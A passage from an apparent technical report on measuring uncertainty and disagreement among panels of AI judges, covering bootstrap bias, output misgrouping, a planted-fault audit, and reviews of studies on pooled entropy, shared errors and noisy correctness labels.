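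### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap shows how much an estimate might vary between samples. The software draws n outputs at random from each judge's n outputs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the disagreement. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval.

Resampling adds the upward bias a second time. For the panel with counts of 3, 3, 1 and 1, the bootstrap estimates average 0.37 bits, while the original estimate is 0.19. The usual correction subtracts the difference, 0.18 bits, from the original estimate. This leaves about 0, which agrees with the permutation test.

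Bootstrap intervals can also be far too narrow. If all four of a judge's outputs are in class X, every resample is too, so the bootstrap shows no variation for that judge. But a judge whose outputs fall in X only half the time has a 6% chance of producing four in a row. The only remedy is to draw more outputs from judges whose sampled outputs all agree.

### When the software misgroups outputs

Suppose all 16 outputs from four judges mean the same thing, but the software puts four of them in a second class. The pooled entropy should be 0, but it is measured as 0.81 bits. How much of this counts as variation within each judge's outputs, and how much as disagreement between judges, depends on whose outputs the software misplaced.

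| Misgrouped outputs | Within-judge uncertainty | Disagreement | Shuffles with at least as much disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each judge | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| Two from each of two judges | 0.5 bits | 0.31 bits | 23% |
| All four from one judge | 0 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.2% |

In the first row, the judges look hesitant. In the last row, one judge appears to contradict the other three, perhaps only because it always writes pressures in a different unit. The permutation test makes this worse because it correctly shows that the pattern is not due to chance but does not distinguish a difference in style from a difference in opinion. An evaluator should therefore read some of the outputs before reporting that one judge dissents. They can also show that judge the majority's claim and ask whether it agrees.

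Errors of this size are plausible. McCabe and colleagues had a person sort GPT-4o mini's answers to 131 short questions into meaning classes. On questions where the person put every answer in one class, an NLI model put 11% of answer pairs in different classes, and GPT-4o mini did so for 20%.

Splitting a class in two never lowers the pooled entropy or the disagreement, and merging two classes never raises either. Moving single outputs between existing classes can change both measures in either direction. Liu proves that the error in the entropy is at most a constant times the share of misgrouped texts, but the constant is too large for this bound to be useful with a small panel. With two classes and a quarter of the outputs misgrouped, the bound on the error is about 1.9 bits, while the entropy itself cannot exceed 1 bit. The evaluator has to measure how often the equivalence test makes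 mistakes.

### An audit with altered claims

One way to measure this is to build pairs of claims whose correct relation is known in advance:

1. Take real claims from the reviews, including some from every judge.
2. Write two new versions of each claim. One keeps the meaning, for example by converting a unit or rephrasing the sentence. The other changes a single unit, number or condition so that the meaning differs.
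3. Have a person confirm that each pair has the intended relation.
4. Run the equivalence test on every pair. Count false splits among the pairs with the same meaning and false merges among the altered ones, separately for each kind of change and each judge.
5. Group the real outputs again with a strict setting and a loose one, and recompute the entropy and its two parts.

In a similar method called mutation testing, software engineers plant small faults in a program and count how many its tests catch. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to AI judges that check class diagrams against written descriptions. A class diagram shows a system's main concepts, their attributes and the relationships between them.

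The researchers started with 50 pairs of diagrams and descriptions and defined 11 kinds of change. Simple rules made five of them, such as deleting a class, and a language model helped with the other six. Each altered diagram contained one planted fault, and there were 547 in all. Three models with two prompts each reviewed every one, which gave 3,282 reviews. The judges found the planted fault in 82.4% of them, but the rate varied widely with the kind of change:

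| Change to the diagram | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Remove an attribute | 62.3% |
| Remove a class | 72.6% |
| Remove a relationship | 72.8% |
| Reverse a relationship | 76.3% |
| Add a plausible but unjustified class | 76.5% |
| Add a plausible but unjustified attribute | 77.2% |
| Add an irrelevant relationship | 77.5% |
| Add a class that belongs in the program code | 86.6% |
| Add an attribute that belongs in the program code | 92.6% |
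| Add a class from an unrelated subject | 95.8% |
| Add an attribute from an unrelated subject | 97.8% |

The judges missed deletions most often, which is a reason for an audit to include many claims with a deleted condition. An average over all kinds of change could look good just because many changes were obvious. However, the study tested whether judges notice faults, so its rates do not measure how often an equivalence test would merge two different claims.

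Delcourt and colleagues also had people check 428 issues that the judges raised about ten unaltered diagrams. GPT-5-mini had found 86.6% of the planted faults and GPT-5.3-Codex 87.1%, but only 35.5% of the issues GPT-5-mini raised about the unaltered diagrams were valid, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. A judge that reports many problems will find more planted faults by luck. Similarly, an equivalence test that always returns "different" would be right about every altered pair, so the audit also needs the pairs that keep their meaning.

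The study's researchers inspected 79 difficult alterations and found that ten had done little harm to the diagram, so an audit should have a person check the pairs. They used software to decide whether a review mentioned the planted fault, by comparing embeddings with a cutoff of 0.55. On 209 reviews labelled by hand, 86% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 95% of the true ones. They chose the cutoff on those same reviews, all from GPT-5-mini, so the software may do worse on other judges' wording.

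An audit needs a fair number of pairs of each kind. If the test makes no mistakes on 30 pairs with a changed unit, its true error rate could still be almost 10%.

The evaluator can use the measured error rates to estimate how much entropy to expect when all outputs agree. Suppose the software has a 5% chance of wrongly separating each output from the rest. If errors are independent, 56% of issues on which all 16 outputs agree will have nonzero entropy, and a single misplaced output gives 0.34 bits. The evaluator can treat values around that level as noise unless the minority claim describes a serious fault.

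For larger values, a person should read one claim from each class whenever the strict and loose groupings give different results.

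## What the entropy predicts in tests, and what it misses

The entropy is useful only if it tends to be higher when the models are wrong. Researchers have mostly tested this on questions with known answers, using AUROC to measure how well the entropy ranks wrong answers above right ones.

Many studies also report accuracy after rejection, which is closer to practical use. Researchers discard the most uncertain answers, perhaps a fifth of them, and measure what share of the rest are right. Averaging this accuracy over many cutoffs gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. That area depends heavily on accuracy before any rejection, so it can't be compared between studies.

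### Teams of models on questions with fixed answers

Till and colleagues tested pooled entropy on 11 tasks, including school mathematics, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. They used 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters. For each team of models, they compared the pooled entropy with the entropy each member would have if it supplied all the responses itself, so any gain came from mixing models and not from extra sampling.

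They concentrated on 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, which they chose using scores on a separate set of tasks.

| Pooled entropy compared with | Average change in AUROC | Teams that improved |
|---|---|---|
| The best member's own entropy | +1.8% | 92% |
| The median member's | +5.6% | 100% |
| The worst member's | +18.8% | 100% |

The changes are relative, so a gain of 1.8% would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.81. The median is the fairer comparison when nobody knows in advance which model suits the task. The teams overlap heavily because they all come from the same 15 models, so the 92% is weaker evidence than 586 separate tests would be.

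The choice of models mattered. Among teams that were strong on average but not necessarily well matched, 81% beat their best member, compared with 68% of teams that were well matched but not necessarily strong. Till and colleagues found that weaker models often dissented when the others were right, which raised the entropy of correct answers. They suspect that strong models gain more from teaming because a strong model's mistakes are more consistent, and so harder to detect by sampling that model alone.

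Till and colleagues grouped the answers by rule, so their results show what pooled entropy can do when grouping is almost free of error. Written reviews are rarely grouped that accurately.

Yu and colleagues tested newer models on 600 questions about images, 400 from ScienceQA and 200 from the harder MMMU-Pro. They formed every team of three from eight small models (about 1 to 4 billion parameters), six large ones (27 to 35 billion) and six commercial ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Pooled entropy was the best predictor of errors for both the small models (average AUROC 0.764) and the large ones (0.906). For the commercial models, between-model disagreement was the best predictor (0.819).

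The difference probably arises because a small model's mistakes often vary from one output to the next, and disagreement does not measure that variation. If commercial models are more consistent, most of the useful information is in the differences between them. This would also apply to a panel of strong AI judges, but Yu and colleagues caution that their six commercial models are not a representative sample.

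The number of models mattered as well. The table shows the average AUROC for teams of small models.

| Score | Teams of two | All eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled entropy | 0.757 | 0.840 |
| Between-model disagreement | 0.709 | 0.588 |
| Entropy of the most consistent member | 0.660 | 0.519 |

With two models, a simple vote did slightly better than pooled entropy. Each model voted for its most frequent answer, and the entropy of the votes had an AUROC of 0.775. With three or more models, pooled entropy did better. Trusting whichever judge varies least is risky, since with eight models that judge's entropy was almost useless for finding errors (last row).

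The scores in the disagreement row may fall partly because of how Yu and colleagues rescale disagreement, which can lower a score even when the value in bits rises.

They also checked whether disagreement identifies questions on which the models' most frequent answers differ. Its AUROC was 0.916 for small models, 0.982 for large ones and 0.874 for commercial ones. High figures are unsurprising here because the score and the label both describe differences between the models' answers. The results confirm that the measure detects conflict, but they don't show that conflict means error.

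### Tests with free-text answers

Sun and colleagues grouped free-text answers using two-way entailment. They tested Collaborative Entropy, which equals pooled entropy when the models have equal weights, on 200 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and, in the larger team, Mistral-7B. On TriviaQA, the AUROCs were:

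| Score | Two models | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Entropy | 0.683 | 0.772 |
| Mean semantic entropy of the models | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| Between-model part alone | 0.661 | 0.716 |

With 200 questions, each of these values is uncertain by about ±0.07, so the gain of 0.013 with two models could easily be due to chance. The gain of 0.085 with three models is more convincing. On SQuAD, Collaborative Entropy scored as high as 0.878.

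The rise from 0.683 to 0.772 doesn't show that a third model improves the measure. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 37.5% when Mistral was added, so the two tests involve different sets of errors.

One of Sun and colleagues' results is also inconsistent with their description of the measure. They say that mean semantic entropy numerically equals the within-model part of their measure under equal weights, but with three models they report different AUROCs for the two, 0.687 and 0.673. This difference is as large as the whole gain with two models.

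Collaborative Entropy did no better than mean semantic entropy at deciding which answers to discard, although the paper's abstract claims stronger results overall. When the researchers kept 80% of the answers from two models, accuracy was 59.3% with Collaborative Entropy and 62.5% with mean semantic entropy.

The corresponding columns for three models seem to be in reverse order. If 37.5% of 200 answers are right, that is 75 answers, so accuracy on 190 kept answers cannot exceed 39.5%. The table gives 43.7% and 46.8% at that level. Both figures are possible if they belong in the 80% column, where more answers are discarded, and mean semantic entropy is then ahead again. In both teams, the gap is about five questions, which is weak evidence that Collaborative Entropy is worse. But a team choosing which findings to send to an engineer cannot assume that a higher AUROC will lead to better choices.

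Yu and colleagues ran a test with longer free text, in which three small models described images to a fourth model over three rounds. The fourth model used these descriptions to answer 100 multiple-choice questions and got 37 wrong. A language model grouped the descriptions by meaning, and the researchers checked whether their entropy predicted the wrong answers. Using the most uncertain round for each question, they obtained these AUROCs:

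| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pooled entropy | 0.619 |
| Entropy of one vote per model | 0.606 |
| Between-model disagreement | 0.599 |
| Mean of the models' own entropies | 0.590 |

With so few questions, the standard error is about 0.06, so the best result is barely distinguishable from chance and the differences between scores mean little. Errors in grouping may have weakened the signal. The test was also indirect, since the fourth model could draw wrong conclusions from accurate descriptions.

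### Errors that one model makes consistently

The main reason to use several judges is that one judge can repeat the same mistake in every output. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comparing models exposes such mistakes. The study used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks, including question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation.

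Their method measures similarity without forming classes. For a chosen model, the steps are:

1. Calculate the average dissimilarity between pairs of the model's own outputs. This is its within-model uncertainty.
2. Calculate the average dissimilarity between its outputs and those of the comparison models. This is the total uncertainty.
3. Subtract the within-model uncertainty from the total to get the disagreement.

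Subtracting the within-judge part from the total gives a disagreement that differs from the one in the entropy calculation and can be negative. Suppose one judge writes X in six of ten outputs and Y in four, while the other judges always write X. If similarity is 1 within a class and 0 between classes, the total is 0.4 and the within-judge part is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, so the disagreement is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08.

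Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the questions from all their tasks and selected the 5% on which a model's own outputs varied least. On these questions, disagreement with other models was still significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. When a model's outputs varied a lot, disagreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Some earlier systems compare models only when one model seems uncertain, so they skip the comparison where it helps most.

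The table shows results for five of the tasks. Each figure is essentially the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over different cutoffs, so lower is better.

| Task | Within-model uncertainty | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT16, translation from German | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 |
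| AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.278 |
| XSum, news summaries | 0.681 | 0.759 | 0.609 |

The total did best in all ten tasks, but disagreement alone did worse than within-model uncertainty in seven. An evaluator looking for errors should therefore rank issues by the total and use disagreement to learn where the uncertainty comes from.

Disagreement predicted errors best when a question had one correct answer that the models phrased in similar ways. Two models can write different but equally good summaries of a news story, so disagreement on XSum was often unrelated to error. Disagreement also predicted errors less well on tasks where the models got different questions right, because a correct answer then often conflicted with other models' wrong ones. Across the ten tasks, a small sample for estimating a correlation, its AUROC correlated at −0.72 with how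 much the models' correct answers complemented one another.

For technical reviews, this suggests that disagreement should be most informative on narrow questions, such as whether the density is in the right unit. It should be less informative on broad ones, such as what the program's most serious weakness is, because several answers may be reasonable. The finding about complementary models is a bigger problem for a panel, since teams often deliberately choose judges that notice different things.

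The total also helped with larger models. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and 0.58 is still close to chance.

### Two cautionary results from single models

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that semantic entropy predicted errors weakly, with an AUROC of 0.595 for one model, Mistral-7B, on 7,617 questions from seven datasets. A classifier that combined semantic entropy with 30 other features, such as whether the answer changed when the model reasoned step by step, reached 0.812.

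The classifier's advantage may be smaller than it looks. When Bera and colleagues trained and tested it on each dataset separately, its AUROC ranged from 0.541 to 0.751. The share of wrong answers varied from 27% to 85% between datasets, so the combined classifier could have raised its AUROC by identifying which dataset a question came from. The separate classifiers also had less training data, which probably explains part of the difference.

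The lowest score was on yes-or-no questions. Results were also poor on a dataset with many unanswerable questions, because Mistral consistently invented answers instead of declining. A judge might similarly invent the same value every time for a parameter that the program never specifies.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* reports much better results but shows how they can mislead. The paper studies when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one. On 250 school mathematics problems, the small model's semantic entropy predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.871, and a second sample of 150 problems gave 0.863. Two runs on artificial arithmetic problems gave 0.830 and 0.867, which also looked strong.

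A rule that used only the number of digits and operations in each arithmetic problem scored 0.839 and 0.830, about the same as entropy, without running any model. On the school problems, a similar measure of difficulty scored only 0.649, so entropy added information there. A test of AI judges needs the same check. If judges disagree more about long programs and also make more mistakes on them, program length might predict errors as well as entropy does.

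Predicting an error is also different from predicting that a second opinion will correct it. On the school problems, entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but it predicted when the larger model would fix the error with an AUROC of only 0.734. On a set of questions about obscure facts, neither model knew enough to answer, so passing the question to the larger model often could not help. An engineer may likewise be unable to settle a disputed finding if the program and its documents lack the information needed.

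Grouping caused problems even in this fairly simple setting. Several outputs correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details, and two-way entailment put them in separate classes, giving nearly the maximum entropy. The researchers fixed this by comparing only the final answers. Attaching the question to each answer also made their NLI model miss matches between almost identical answers. But the founding studies recommend attaching the question, so evaluators should test both versions on their own claims.

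### Tests on AI judges

Studies of AI judges show real disagreement, different standards and apparent agreement that carries little information. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had six models assess GPT-4o mini's responses to about 350 prompts. Most of the prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm and similar subjects. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, helpful and culturally sensitive, and gave a one-line explanation each time.

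The judges' ratings differed less on overtly harmful subjects than on advice. When they rated the prompts themselves, no judge rated more than about 7% of the violence prompts safe. For the advice and decision prompts, the share rated safe ranged from 13% for Gemma to 81% for Llama. Much of that gap arose because Gemma put most of these prompts in a middle category, "dual-use".

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated each response into five other languages and checked whether a judge's verdict stayed the same. The table shows the verdicts on whether advice and decision responses were safe.

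| Judge | Raw agreement across languages | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | undefined |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 |
| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 |

Claude Haiku had the lowest raw agreement but the highest alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o mini gave every response the same verdict, so its perfect consistency does not show that it could tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Its entropy over the six versions of any response would be 0 bits, the same as a reliable judge's. An evaluator should therefore check that a judge's verdicts vary across responses before treating low entropy as confidence.

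The study had no correct verdicts to compare with, so it measured consistency and not accuracy.

Other evidence suggests that when models disagree, the case is often difficult for people too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Thirteen models, the three researchers and 165 crowd workers applied the same written rules to decide whether each text belonged in a category. The models disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the researchers. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves.

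Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should read. For a panel of AI judges, this supports sending high-entropy findings to an engineer. But engineers may also disagree about these findings, so one engineer's answer might be only another opinion. A second engineer's independent answer would help show whether the question has a clear answer.

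Both studies used fixed labels. None of the eight studies in this section tests whether entropy over meaning classes predicts errors in free-text reviews of technical work. Such reviews would be difficult to group by meaning and would lack a simple answer key.

### When every judge is wrong

Pooling different models reduces the risk of a unanimous error only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

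Suppose every judge is wrong about a fifth of yes-or-no issues and gives the same answer every time it is asked. The table compares judges whose errors are independent with judges who share half their errors, so that they are all wrong on the same 10% of issues and err independently on the rest.

| Judges | Errors | Issues with zero entropy | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Independent | 52% | 1.5% |
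| 3 | Half shared | 73% | 14% |
| 10 | Independent | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 10 | Half shared | 38% | 27% |

When judges share errors, adding judges makes unanimous findings less trustworthy. A larger panel agrees less often when it is right, because any one judge can dissent, but it still agrees on every shared error. Hidden errors stay at 10 in every 100 issues however many judges the team adds.

Evidence is mixed on whether this problem grows as models improve. Till and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which indicates that stronger models can fail in more similar ways. But in Till and colleagues' own tests, stronger teams gained more from pooling. They suggest that as models get stronger, their errors may become more like other models' errors, which makes a team less useful, but also more consistent from one output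 to the next, which makes a team more useful compared with a single model. Their largest model had 141 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to current frontier models.

A team can estimate the rate of shared errors for its own judges by planting faults in programs, as Delcourt and colleagues did with class diagrams, and counting how often all the judges miss the same fault. If three judges each miss 20% of the planted faults, independent errors would make all three miss a fault 0.8% of the time. A much higher rate means the judges share blind spots or some of the faults are harder to find. In either case, low entropy is weaker evidence that the judges are right than it would be if their errors were independent. Faults planted by hand may be easier to notice than real ones, so this estimate could be too low.

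### When disagreement does not mean error

High entropy can come from an unclear question, several valid answers or judges that apply different standards. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying an incomplete set of coding rules increased agreement among people and between people and models. The models hadn't changed, so part of the earlier disagreement came from the rules.

Judges that apply different standards can disagree in the same way on many responses. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku called most of the responses in the advice and decision group unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice. If Haiku always calls a response unsafe and the other five judges always call it safe, the entropy is 0.65 bits, all of it from disagreement between judges. Over 300 responses, this would look like hundreds of disputed cases, but one decision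 about whether the advice is acceptable would settle most of them. An evaluator should therefore check whether a judge keeps dissenting for the same reason before sending its findings to an engineer one by one.

Sun and colleagues interpret the two parts of the entropy by dividing results into four groups. Each group has at least one plausible explanation besides theirs.

| Within-judge uncertainty | Between-judge disagreement | Sun and colleagues' interpretation | Another explanation |
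|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The models are very sure | They share an error |
| Low | High | The models are confident but disagree | They read an unclear instruction differently |
| High | Low | Several reasonable answers exist | They all lack the same fact and guess |
| High | High | The models do not know | There are many valid answers, and each model favours some of them |

Reading a few outputs from each class will often show which explanation applies.

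### Unreliable correctness labels

Every AUROC depends on the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. Till and colleagues could check multiple-choice and mathematical answers by rule. Hamidieh and colleagues had another language model, Llama-3-70B, decide whether free-text answers were correct. Bera and colleagues marked an answer as correct if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of a reference answer, which they acknowledge is a noisy substitute for checking facts.

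Random labelling mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and b the share of answers labelled right that really are right. If the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If both shares are 90%, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. If a is 70% and b is 90%, a true AUROC of 0.66 appears as about 0.60, close to what Bera and colleagues found for semantic entropy. They did not measure their labels' error rate, so this shows only that poor labels could explain part of the weak result.

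Labelling mistakes can also make a measure look better than it is. A correct answer with extra details may be labelled wrong because its embedding similarity to a short reference answer falls below the cutoff. The same details can split a model's outputs into more classes and raise their entropy. Entropy would then seem to predict errors when wordiness had affected both the entropy and the label. A similar problem can arise when the same model groups and labels the outputs, since it may misinterpret a technical term in both steps.

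To test the entropy on a panel of technical judges, an expert would need to label the findings as right or wrong without seeing the entropy or how many judges agreed. A second expert should label some of the same findings, because the first may be wrong or apply a different standard. The test would also need many findings. With 50 wrong and 150 right, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.09, which is larger than most of the gains from pooling models in these studies.
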